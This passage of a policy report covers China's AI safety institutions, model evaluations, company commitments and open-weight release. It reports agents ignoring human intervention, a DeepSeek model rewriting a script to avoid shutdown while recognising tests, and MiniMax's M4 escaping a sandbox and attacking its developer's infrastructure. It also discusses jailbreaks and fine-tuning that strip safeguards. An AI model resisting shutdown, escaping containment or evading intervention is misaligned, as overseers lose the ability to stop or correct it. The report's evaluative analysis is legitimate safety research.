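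The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the member best equipped to test such models. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that evaluators need to understand a model's training and internal workings, which people learn by building large models themselves. But the laboratory's own models compete with those it would judge. Triolo also finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

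### A voice abroad without duties at home

Singer and colleagues argue that CnAISDA's design lets China take part in international discussions without imposing binding rules on frontier AI safety that might make its companies less competitive. They think the government supports CnAISDA mainly to have a role in global AI governance.

The network is directed at foreign audiences. Its founders launched it in Paris and described its purpose as representing China in dialogue with foreign institutes. AI Frontiers reported that in October 2025, eight months after the launch, the network still had no Chinese-language website. It would presumably have one if it were meant to examine Chinese developers.

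The claim about motive is harder to prove, because the government hasn't published its reasons. The network structure isn't much evidence by itself, because Canada and France chose the same one. Chinese companies didn't need CnAISDA to escape binding tests for catastrophic risks, since no such tests existed before it and the CAC could introduce them at any time without consulting the network. The British institute doesn't write binding rules either. The difference in resources is stronger evidence. Britain paid for a hundred people to examine models, while China gave its network a website and a list of prominent members.

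CnAISDA's founders could still use their standing abroad to change policy at home. Singer and colleagues see a hint of this in Xi's remarks to the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch. The evidence is weak, since TC260 was already working on emergency response. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, the expert who briefed the Politburo, also hadn't spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Three months later, Zheng warned at WAIC that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control, so by then the concern had at least spread beyond the founders' circle.

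Triolo views the design more favourably. He thinks foreigners asked the wrong question when they kept asking where China's safety institute was, because China often spreads work on strategic technologies across overlapping bodies, as it has with semiconductors and quantum technology. On his account, Shanghai is building the technical tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to fit the results into international standards.

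This describes the research well but leaves open who would examine a dangerous model if its developer refused to cooperate. Triolo says that China has yet to turn these strengths into a trusted national capability for independent testing. His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, gives a bleaker account, reporting that China's leading AI companies generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that the authorities still care mostly about controlling information. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo was mostly describing the safety institutions, while Graylin was mostly describing the companies and regulators whose behaviour those institutions would have to change.

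### From the main stage to a closed room

CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. The speakers included Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The companies' revised safety commitments, which CAICT had first issued in December 2024, also came out there.

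Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation at the NDRC, said the founding institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI notes that no official had publicly confirmed this before. Huo's statement fits what people told Sheehan about CnAISDA coming under the NDRC, but he didn't say whether the support included money or authority.

A year later, the network's event was much smaller. On July 18, 2026, just over 70 people attended its closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The institute's own public forum on AI governance drew more than 300 people the same day, it reported in *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

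The smaller event may have been more useful to other safety institutes, because people can discuss test methods more frankly there than on stage at the larger one. Yao sorted the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented the Tsinghua team's work on automated safety testing. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a "maturity model" for grading safety capabilities, and the participants discussed whether countries could recognize one another's standards. Members of WAIC delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, India and elsewhere attended. Outsiders can't check what, if anything, the participants agreed on.

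The network now describes its future work more broadly than it did in Paris. Besides international dialogue, it plans to advance research on evaluating frontier AI and to promote safety standards. There is still no public sign that it has gained staff, a budget or a testing role. The tests Yao presented were Tsinghua's, and in 2026 CAICT, not CnAISDA, invited Chinese companies to register for safety assessments (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026). Companies that expect a bad score can stay away from CAICT's evaluations, and Elmgren and Guest think those that join do so at least partly to show customers a good one.

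### The new hub at Tsinghua

The newest safety organization in Beijing, the 清智人工智能安全枢纽 (roughly, the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub), opened a few days before the 2026 conference. It belongs to Yao's College of AI at Tsinghua University, which announced on July 21 that it had held the launch ceremony together with an international academic symposium.

Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, attended the launch. In the notes to the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he writes that speakers wanted to emulate Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which both bring safety researchers from different organizations together to work in one place. The speakers counted about sixteen such hubs worldwide. They want to send Chinese students to the other hubs and bring foreign researchers to Beijing. A European professor on the founding board is moving to Beijing.

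The hub could fill a gap. Most of the Western AI safety field grew out of non-profit organizations whose donors were willing to fund unpopular ideas for years. China has no comparable sector, so its safety researchers work mainly in universities, where they have to consider their careers and their institutions' expectations. There are now many more of these researchers, and Concordia AI's database shows Chinese output rising from a couple of frontier safety papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. The hub can help them find collaborators, but nothing in its announced plans would make it a national testing institute.

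Tsinghua opened another body with a similar name in April 2026, a United Nations University hub for ethical and responsible AI. It sits in Xue's institute and works on research, policy and practice, according to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Launch the UNU Hub* (2026). Foreign visitors could easily confuse these bodies.

### Has WAICO replaced it?

On the day of CnAISDA's plenary in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. CnAISDA was a network whose main job was to represent China abroad, so it had some reason to worry about a rival backed by the premier. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was founded on July 16, 2026, with 29 founding states.

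WAICO hasn't replaced CnAISDA so far. The network held its closed-door dialogue two days after the signing, and its Tsinghua hosts wrote that it would continue to represent China in exchanges with safety institutes around the world. WAICO is an organization of governments, which Graylin and colleagues describe as aimed at infrastructure and skills in developing countries, and no major Western democracy has joined. CnAISDA talks to scientists and safety institutes, and several of the most important institutes belong to those democracies.

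But WAICO has received most of the attention. Xi presented it as a milestone in his speech at the conference, while CnAISDA met in the evening without an audience. Graylin suggests that outside countries could help WAICO with technical work on standards for evaluating AI. If WAICO takes up that work, it will enter a field that CnAISDA has just begun to claim, with far more money and political support than CnAISDA has.

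## Safety testing and company commitments

Chinese evaluators test many AI models, but "safety test" can mean several things. A content test checks whether a model's answers follow the rules, such as state limits on political speech. A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone who tries hard to misuse it, for instance by finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw. Neither result obliges the developer to act unless it has committed in advance to strengthen safeguards, delay a release or stop work if a model reaches a certain level. Chinese law requires content tests for most major public chatbots but leaves dangerous-capability tests and advance commitments to developers.

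Many evaluators also measure safeguards, meaning whether a model refuses dangerous requests and how easily an attacker can get around its refusals. A capable model becomes dangerous when someone removes its safeguards, however good they were, while a less capable model may be fairly harmless even with poor ones.

### What Chinese evaluators have found

In February 2026 Zeng Yi's Beijing institute published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one of the broadest Chinese safety evaluations. It tested 22 models from Chinese and American developers on 94 kinds of risk, from privacy leaks to self-replication, first with direct questions and then with five jailbreak methods.

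Nearly all the models did well on ordinary content safety and much worse on agents, scientific research, robots, social manipulation and catastrophic risks. In agent tasks, some models pursued their goal so persistently that they ignored human attempts to intervene. Tong and colleagues think developers have trained models thoroughly on the risks defined earliest, and that many defences still react to suspicious words rather than the intention behind a request. If so, a company could do very well on the tests Chinese regulators require while making little progress on catastrophic risk.

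Anthropic's Claude models ranked safest of 18 models tested, with the DeepSeek and GPT families level or close behind. The ranking is relative, so even the safest model could be unsafe. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, did worse than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures. Tong and colleagues treat this as evidence of a trade-off between performance and safety. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but it shows that a developer can make a model less safe while improving its reasoning, which the official formula is supposed to prevent.

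The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses fixed limits, set out in a framework it published with Concordia AI in July 2025. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger protection and more oversight. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or release. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model crosses one of the red lines in biology if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Evaluators test for this partly with existing question sets on hazardous biology and laboratory work.

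The laboratory then tested leading models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and AI that does its own AI research. In 2025, all the recent frontier models it tested were in the green or yellow zones. The laboratory updated the work in February 2026 with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, saying that AI was changing too fast for an older assessment to remain reliable.

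There is no agreed definition of a red line, so the finding that no model had crossed one offers limited reassurance. The Cognitive Revolution lists a Chinese paper from December 2024 titled *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about similar models if they use different tests or draw the line in different places.

CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, has concentrated on more immediate misuse. For a November 2025 report, it tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One concern was how often non-professionals obtained complete attack code. AI Safety in China gave a harsher summary of what appear to be the same tests, writing that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse.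 Both descriptions could be accurate if some poorly guarded models weren't good enough at hacking to be rated high risk.

CAICT's voluntary 2026 evaluations work more like a certification service. According to ChinAI, CAICT tests models in June and July, then issues certificates and publicizes the results. This gives companies a reason to fix the problems CAICT tests for, but not to submit their most powerful unreleased models.

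Another institute under the same ministry began recruiting partners for a new benchmark on July 13, 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, using automated stress tests and human oversight. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories. The compulsory content test also covers 31 risks, so the institute probably plans to measure the same list more rigorously. That would help companies comply with existing rules, but there is little sign in the six areas listed that the benchmark will test for biological weapons or loss of control.

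Concordia AI tracks those areas in its Frontier AI Risk Monitor. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers worldwide. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only 40 percent of the models scored above 80 out of 100 on one measure of safeguards, and a fifth scored below 60. Results on honesty were worse, with only four models above 80. Concordia treats honesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

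Concordia AI reported that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The second version of its monitor, launched in July, plots capability against safety for 47 models. Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, thinks the results show that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones. He adds that most of the gap between the two countries would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded, since the other American companies look much more like the Chinese ones.

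### An outside test of DeepSeek

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on November 26, 2026, is the most detailed public test of a single Chinese model. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance and designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek couldn't review or veto the findings. The evaluators tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with its predecessor and three competitors: Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

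In all five areas, DeepSeek's model was less capable of causing harm than the best open-weight and proprietary models. It could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. Its ability to copy or improve itself was limited.

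The model's safeguards had improved a lot since the previous version, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. The provider can run guardrails on its own service, but someone who downloads the model can leave them out.

The result that attracted most attention was that, without guardrails, the model rewrote a script to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. Concordia AI warns that the model often seemed to recognize benchmarks of this kind as tests. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, or it might act as if the scenario were fictional, so the 40 percent figure isn't a good estimate of how often it would resist shutdown in real use. The result is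 still worrying for anyone who relies on being able to stop an agent.

Concordia helped write the framework whose red-line categories DeepSeek now refers to, and is therefore not a complete outsider. Its evaluators had access only through DeepSeek's programming interface, as an ordinary customer would, so they could not examine the model's inner workings or test what a determined attacker could do by retraining the downloaded version. Even so, DeepSeek let another organization publish unflattering results about its main product, which few Chinese companies have done.

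### Tests by foreign governments

The American government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the American models solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions.

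CAISI also tests Chinese models for political content. It measured how closely answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic matched the Communist Party's talking points. One result was about 26 percent, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Chinese regulators want models to follow the official line, so a model that does well in China's compulsory test will tend to do badly in CAISI's. American and Chinese officials could run the same test and still disagree about which model was safer.

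| Model | What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five areas | About eight months behind the best American models |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute | About six months behind |

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the US frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*; benchmarks described in Digital Today). It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the joint test of K3, which Lawfare estimates is six months behind. The two estimates don't prove that the gap is closing, because one is for overall capability and the other mainly for hacking. But if Chinese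 developers are only six to eight months behind, any dangerous ability that appears in an American model could soon appear in a Chinese one with weaker safeguards.

American officials have made it easy for Chinese readers to dismiss these tests. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in a NIST statement that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. In September 2026, the journal 文化纵横 (*Beijing Cultural Review*) responded not to a CAISI test but to a Washington think tank that wanted the US government to assess major Chinese models within 72 hours of release. In *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the journal's editors called the alleged security threats material for lobbying the American state to suppress China.

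The concern about weak safeguards doesn't depend on American testers, because Concordia, which is based in China, found the same kind of weakness in a later DeepSeek model. The editors still have reason to question CAISI's motives, since it belongs to a department that promotes American technology.

### What the companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance has close ties to the state. Four government bodies, including the NDRC and the CAC, led its creation in 2017, and Luong and Arnold (2021) found in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* that state-owned companies and government members made up nearly half of its vice-chairs. The alliance also helped distribute subsidies. A company might therefore have found it awkward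 to refuse to sign, even though the commitments aren't law.

The natural comparison is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The table covers the main clauses of the Seoul text.

| Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 and July 2025 |
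|---|---|
| Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Assess safety before release and keep testing throughout the model's life, including red teaming and alignment checks |
| Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | No thresholds, though the 2025 version promises stronger assessment of misuse "in frontier fields" |
| Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Set up ways to manage vulnerabilities and other risks, and fix problems promptly |
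| Say what happens when a model reaches a threshold; if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough, don't develop or deploy it | No promise to stop |
| Keep improving the ability to do all this | Support research on frontier safety |
| Assign responsibility and resources inside the company | Set up a safety team or similar structure |
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, report on how it works, and explain what part outsiders play | A general promise to disclose safety practices |

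The Chinese and Seoul texts are similar on testing, though the Chinese one is more specific about methods such as red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. They differ mainly in what they require after a bad result. A company could find that its model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, release it with some extra filtering, and still argue that it had kept the Chinese commitments. The Seoul text would require the company to explain why the risk was still below a threshold it had published.

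Five companies that hadn't signed the safety commitments in December 2024 signed the updated version at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues say its new clause on misuse in high-risk scenarios may refer to catastrophic risk. The wording is broad enough to cover fraud or forged videos too.

Chinese experts have since recommended something much closer to the Seoul approach. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report that Zeng Yi co-led, deals separately with harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. For these, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance, and keep the ability to roll a model back or shut it down. It treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns today, and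 describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as still poorly understood.

The report also assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did fairly well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the report, but it carries a notice that it doesn't represent the position of any institution or country, so their involvement isn't evidence that the companies have accepted its recommendations.

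### What the companies have published

Companies' promises to test are hard to check when they don't publish the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), and only nine models had results available by launch.

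The figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The count goes back to 2021, when there was less reason to publish such tests, and treats frontier models and other releases alike. Companies may also have tested models without publishing anything. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but kept the results private. Private tests can make a product safer, but outsiders can't use them to check whether a company met its commitments.

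The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies' practices in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains, they relied mostly on public information. These are some of the grades from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026):

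| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F |

DeepSeek received an F from the American reviewers but placed near the top of the Beijing ranking. The difference may be explained by what each group scored: the reviewers graded what the company disclosed about its policies, while Tong and colleagues graded how its models behaved. DeepSeek and Alibaba also did not answer the institute's survey, which probably lowered their grades. Both evaluations came before DeepSeek published its outside assessment.

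Chinese companies may keep quiet about safety for several reasons. Experts cited by DigiTimes say the authorities are alert to AI's dangers, so companies avoid publicity that might damage market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore says American developers have more to gain from publishing because risk reports help them raise money. Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would consider it presumptuous to publish their own. These explanations are plausible and could all be true, but none excuses the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, who had promised to publish a framework and had not done so as of Labenz's visit in July 2026.

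### Which developers have thresholds

A frontier safety policy is a company's written plan for acting on test results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluator METR, lists what early policies shared, including thorough capability tests and conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. At least twelve companies worldwide had such policies by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

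On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It seems to be the first major Chinese developer to publish such a policy. DeepSeek sorts models it has developed but not yet released into three tiers, L1 to L3, with additional requirements for the upper two, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). On paper, the company checks models for catastrophic risks before release, whereas the assessment that Chinese law requires before a public launch is mostly about content.

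Putting a model online and publishing its weights require separate approvals. For the weights, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is a sensible way to judge how much danger a release would add, but it is a weaker limit than a fixed red line because the standard loosens whenever a competitor releases something more dangerous.

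The policy is too new for anyone to know whether DeepSeek would delay a profitable model because of it. The company applies the tiers itself, and no Chinese regulator has said it will check. An outside assessment before each major release would make the policy more credible. DeepSeek has shown it can arrange one, but Concordia's report came out more than three months after August 13, which appears to be the date in the model's name ("0813").

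According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot limited Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and ByteDance set up a safety department. In early December, MiniMax withheld some abilities from the public version of its new M4 model and offered them only to a limited group of approved Chinese research institutions. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that M4 had broken published encryption schemes during testing and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software. The model had also escaped from a sandbox and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure.

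Ma's article in Global Times, a state newspaper, presents these restrictions as proof of Chinese companies' sense of responsibility. MiniMax did give up some openness for safety, which is more than many developers have done. But a company that decides what to restrict after seeing what its model can do makes that decision when it has the most to lose from a delay. With thresholds, a company is meant to decide publicly, before it reaches that point.

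The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines are the most developed Chinese thresholds, but they are a model for companies to adopt and don't bind Alibaba or Tencent. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require catastrophic-risk evaluations and frontier safety policies. They argue this would fit into China's existing emergency system, because thresholds would help with the prevention and early-warning stages that officials already require for other disasters.

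### Counting safety papers

Research has grown much faster than corporate disclosure. Chinese researchers published a couple of frontier safety papers a month in 2023, an average of nearly 15 a month by spring 2024, and between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Eleven groups wrote a substantial share of the papers published up to spring 2024, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

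The increase is good evidence that more Chinese scientists find the subject worth their time and can publish on it without much difficulty. Their interests also go well beyond content control. Recent papers cover deception, the internal mechanisms behind a model's decisions, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. Labenz found that many of them closely parallel Western work.

The totals are much weaker evidence of how safe Chinese AI is. A month's count would be about the same whether the papers included a method that every laboratory later adopted or fifty small variations on an old benchmark. The count also depends on how Concordia defines a frontier safety paper, and some of the growth may reflect the growth of AI research in general. Comparisons with other countries are even rougher. Labenz puts the monthly figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries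 at between 50 and a few hundred, so China could be nearly equal or far behind.

A count of papers also misses unpublished work. Labenz saw a presentation in Shanghai on isolating a model's hazardous abilities so that developers could switch them off, but could find no paper about it online. The count also doesn't show whether companies use the research. Chinese researchers published more than 31 frontier safety papers in a typical month of mid-2026, while SemiAnalysis could find safety results for only 31 models from China's nine leading developers since 2021.

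## Open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's weights, people who run the model themselves can do without most of the safeguards around it, as with the DeepSeek model that Concordia AI tested. Chinese companies still publish many of their best models, with the government's encouragement. Open release is the hardest test of the official view that growth and safety support each other, because letting anyone run a model helps it spread but also leaves its developer unable to control it.

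### Why China gives models away

A factory or hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, adapt it to its work and keep its data in-house, without paying the developer for each use. This is a cheap way to spread AI through an economy, and the State Council made open-source software one of the foundations of AI Plus. Developers abroad who build products on a Chinese model get used to its tools and formats, which can become standards without negotiation between governments. Chinese models have gained ground abroad since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 because they are cheap and keep improving, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

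Open weights also make users less dependent on American suppliers. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals lose access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Washington later lifted the controls on Fable. No government can cut off access this way to a model that already runs on a customer's own machines. But Chinese developers still want American chips to train their next models.

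China gains more clearly from open release than its AI companies do, because other firms can sell access to a model once its developer gives away the weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of forecasts from July 2026, describes the heads of the leading Chinese laboratories as sincere believers in open source, but says some developers have already begun to close their models to make money.

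### What a developer gives up

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how easy this is. A small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write the examples itself. Researchers have also tried to remove hazardous knowledge from models, but others defeated some of the best methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even a customer with innocent aims can weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ordinary data.

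Removing hazardous material from the training data seems to be a more durable safeguard, because users can't easily recover knowledge the model never learned. But users can still supply the missing material through a search tool or a document, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which texts produce which abilities.

The largest models are harder to abuse because they need expensive hardware and skilled staff. This protection is limited, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else.

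A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. A company can fix a fault in an online service for all its users at once, but if the fault is in published weights, it can only release a better version, and people who prefer the old one can keep it.

### Fu Ying, Yoshua Bengio and GLM-5.3

Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed about open models at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Fu argued that openness helps people find and fix a model's faults. Bengio feared that it would also give dangerous abilities to people who want to do harm. Both can be right, because they had different users in mind.

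Z.ai's GLM-5.3 provides some evidence for each side. The company announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because it had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit such flaws, the company reported a score of 54.4, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Z.ai first limited the model to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai published the weights two weeks after the announcement, on August 28.

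Z.ai had already worked with universities and Chinese security firms to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects using the model, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). More than 1,000 were of medium or high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS. This supports Fu's belief that giving more people access helps them find faults, at least in other software, but it is weak evidence for publishing weights because the partners found the flaws while access was still restricted. Full release mainly helps defenders whom no company would choose as partners, such as a small hospital or a university in a poor country.

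After the release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an assessment by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards. It also noted that the model's abilities could help defenders.

On the evidence so far, Fu is right that outsiders can find faults in an open model. Researchers can study its inner workings and test what happens when someone tampers with it, which they can't do through an ordinary online service. Bengio is right that finding a fault doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded. His argument also grows stronger as models improve, because a model with expert hacking skills could do a lot of damage once its safeguards are removed, unlike a 2023 chatbot, which could do little.

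Bengio accepts that some models can be open. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by Bengio, acknowledges that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. The practical dispute is about at what point to stop releasing weights.

### The framework of November 2026

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI and Z.ai. Their framework is voluntary for developers and covers only open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the frontier. Its red and yellow lines come from the framework that Concordia AI developed with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They argue that an open model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

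To decide how much lower, a developer considers four things:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and who can oversee them there.
- **Threat source:** who might misuse it, from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to organizations with as much money and skill as the developer.
- **Enabling capability:** what a skilled team could get out of the model after fine-tuning it, not just what it does as released.
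- **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent or absorb the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. Suppose a model can help an experienced hacker attack a bank. A company offering it online could watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. If the company published the weights, it would have to assume that someone will remove the model's refusals and that nobody will monitor how it is used.

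Before training, a developer should filter the data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, its testers should attack the model as a determined outsider would, including by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes, and give auditors full access to the weights. They should also compare the results with what existing tools can do. Models more capable than the best closed models need the most testing and an outside audit, while those well below that level need only light checks. After an important change to the model, the developer should retest the affected parts.

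The results place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable, even after harmful modification | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems |
| Yellow: tolerable with extra protection | Release in stages, restrict downloads to approved users, or offer the model online while deciding about the weights |
| Red: a red line crossed | Suspend or postpone release until a new evaluation |

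A developer that discovers only after release that its model belongs in the red zone has to rely on others, such as the websites that host copies and the companies that build on them.

This is a much better guide to open release than the industry commitments of 2024 and 2025, because it includes a point at which a company should stop. The thresholds are still vague, since Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the four factors together but don't provide a formula for weighing them. Tse and colleagues also make the threshold depend on the receiving society's resilience, but published weights reach every society at once. A model that Beijing's banks can withstand might seriously endanger hospitals in a country with few security specialists. A cautious developer would have to set the threshold for the least prepared country, which would rule out many releases.

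They cover open release only as a source of misuse and accidents, and leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. That is debatable, because in Concordia AI's own tests, DeepSeek's model resisted being switched off far more often without guardrails than with them. Those tests have serious limits, but they suggest that users who remove the guardrails also lose some protection against loss of control.

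Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release done properly, in which the developer published the full weights only after safety evaluations were complete. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for that developer. Tse and colleagues don't say which zone the model was in or what happened when testers tampered with it. Staging gave defenders a useful two-week head start, but it couldn't make the safeguards last once the weights were out.

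### The proposed limits on foreign access

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other technology companies about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and the NDRC took part. Officials discussed limits on both closed and open models, but they hadn't settled the scope and might apply the limits only to future models. One of Reuters' sources said officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

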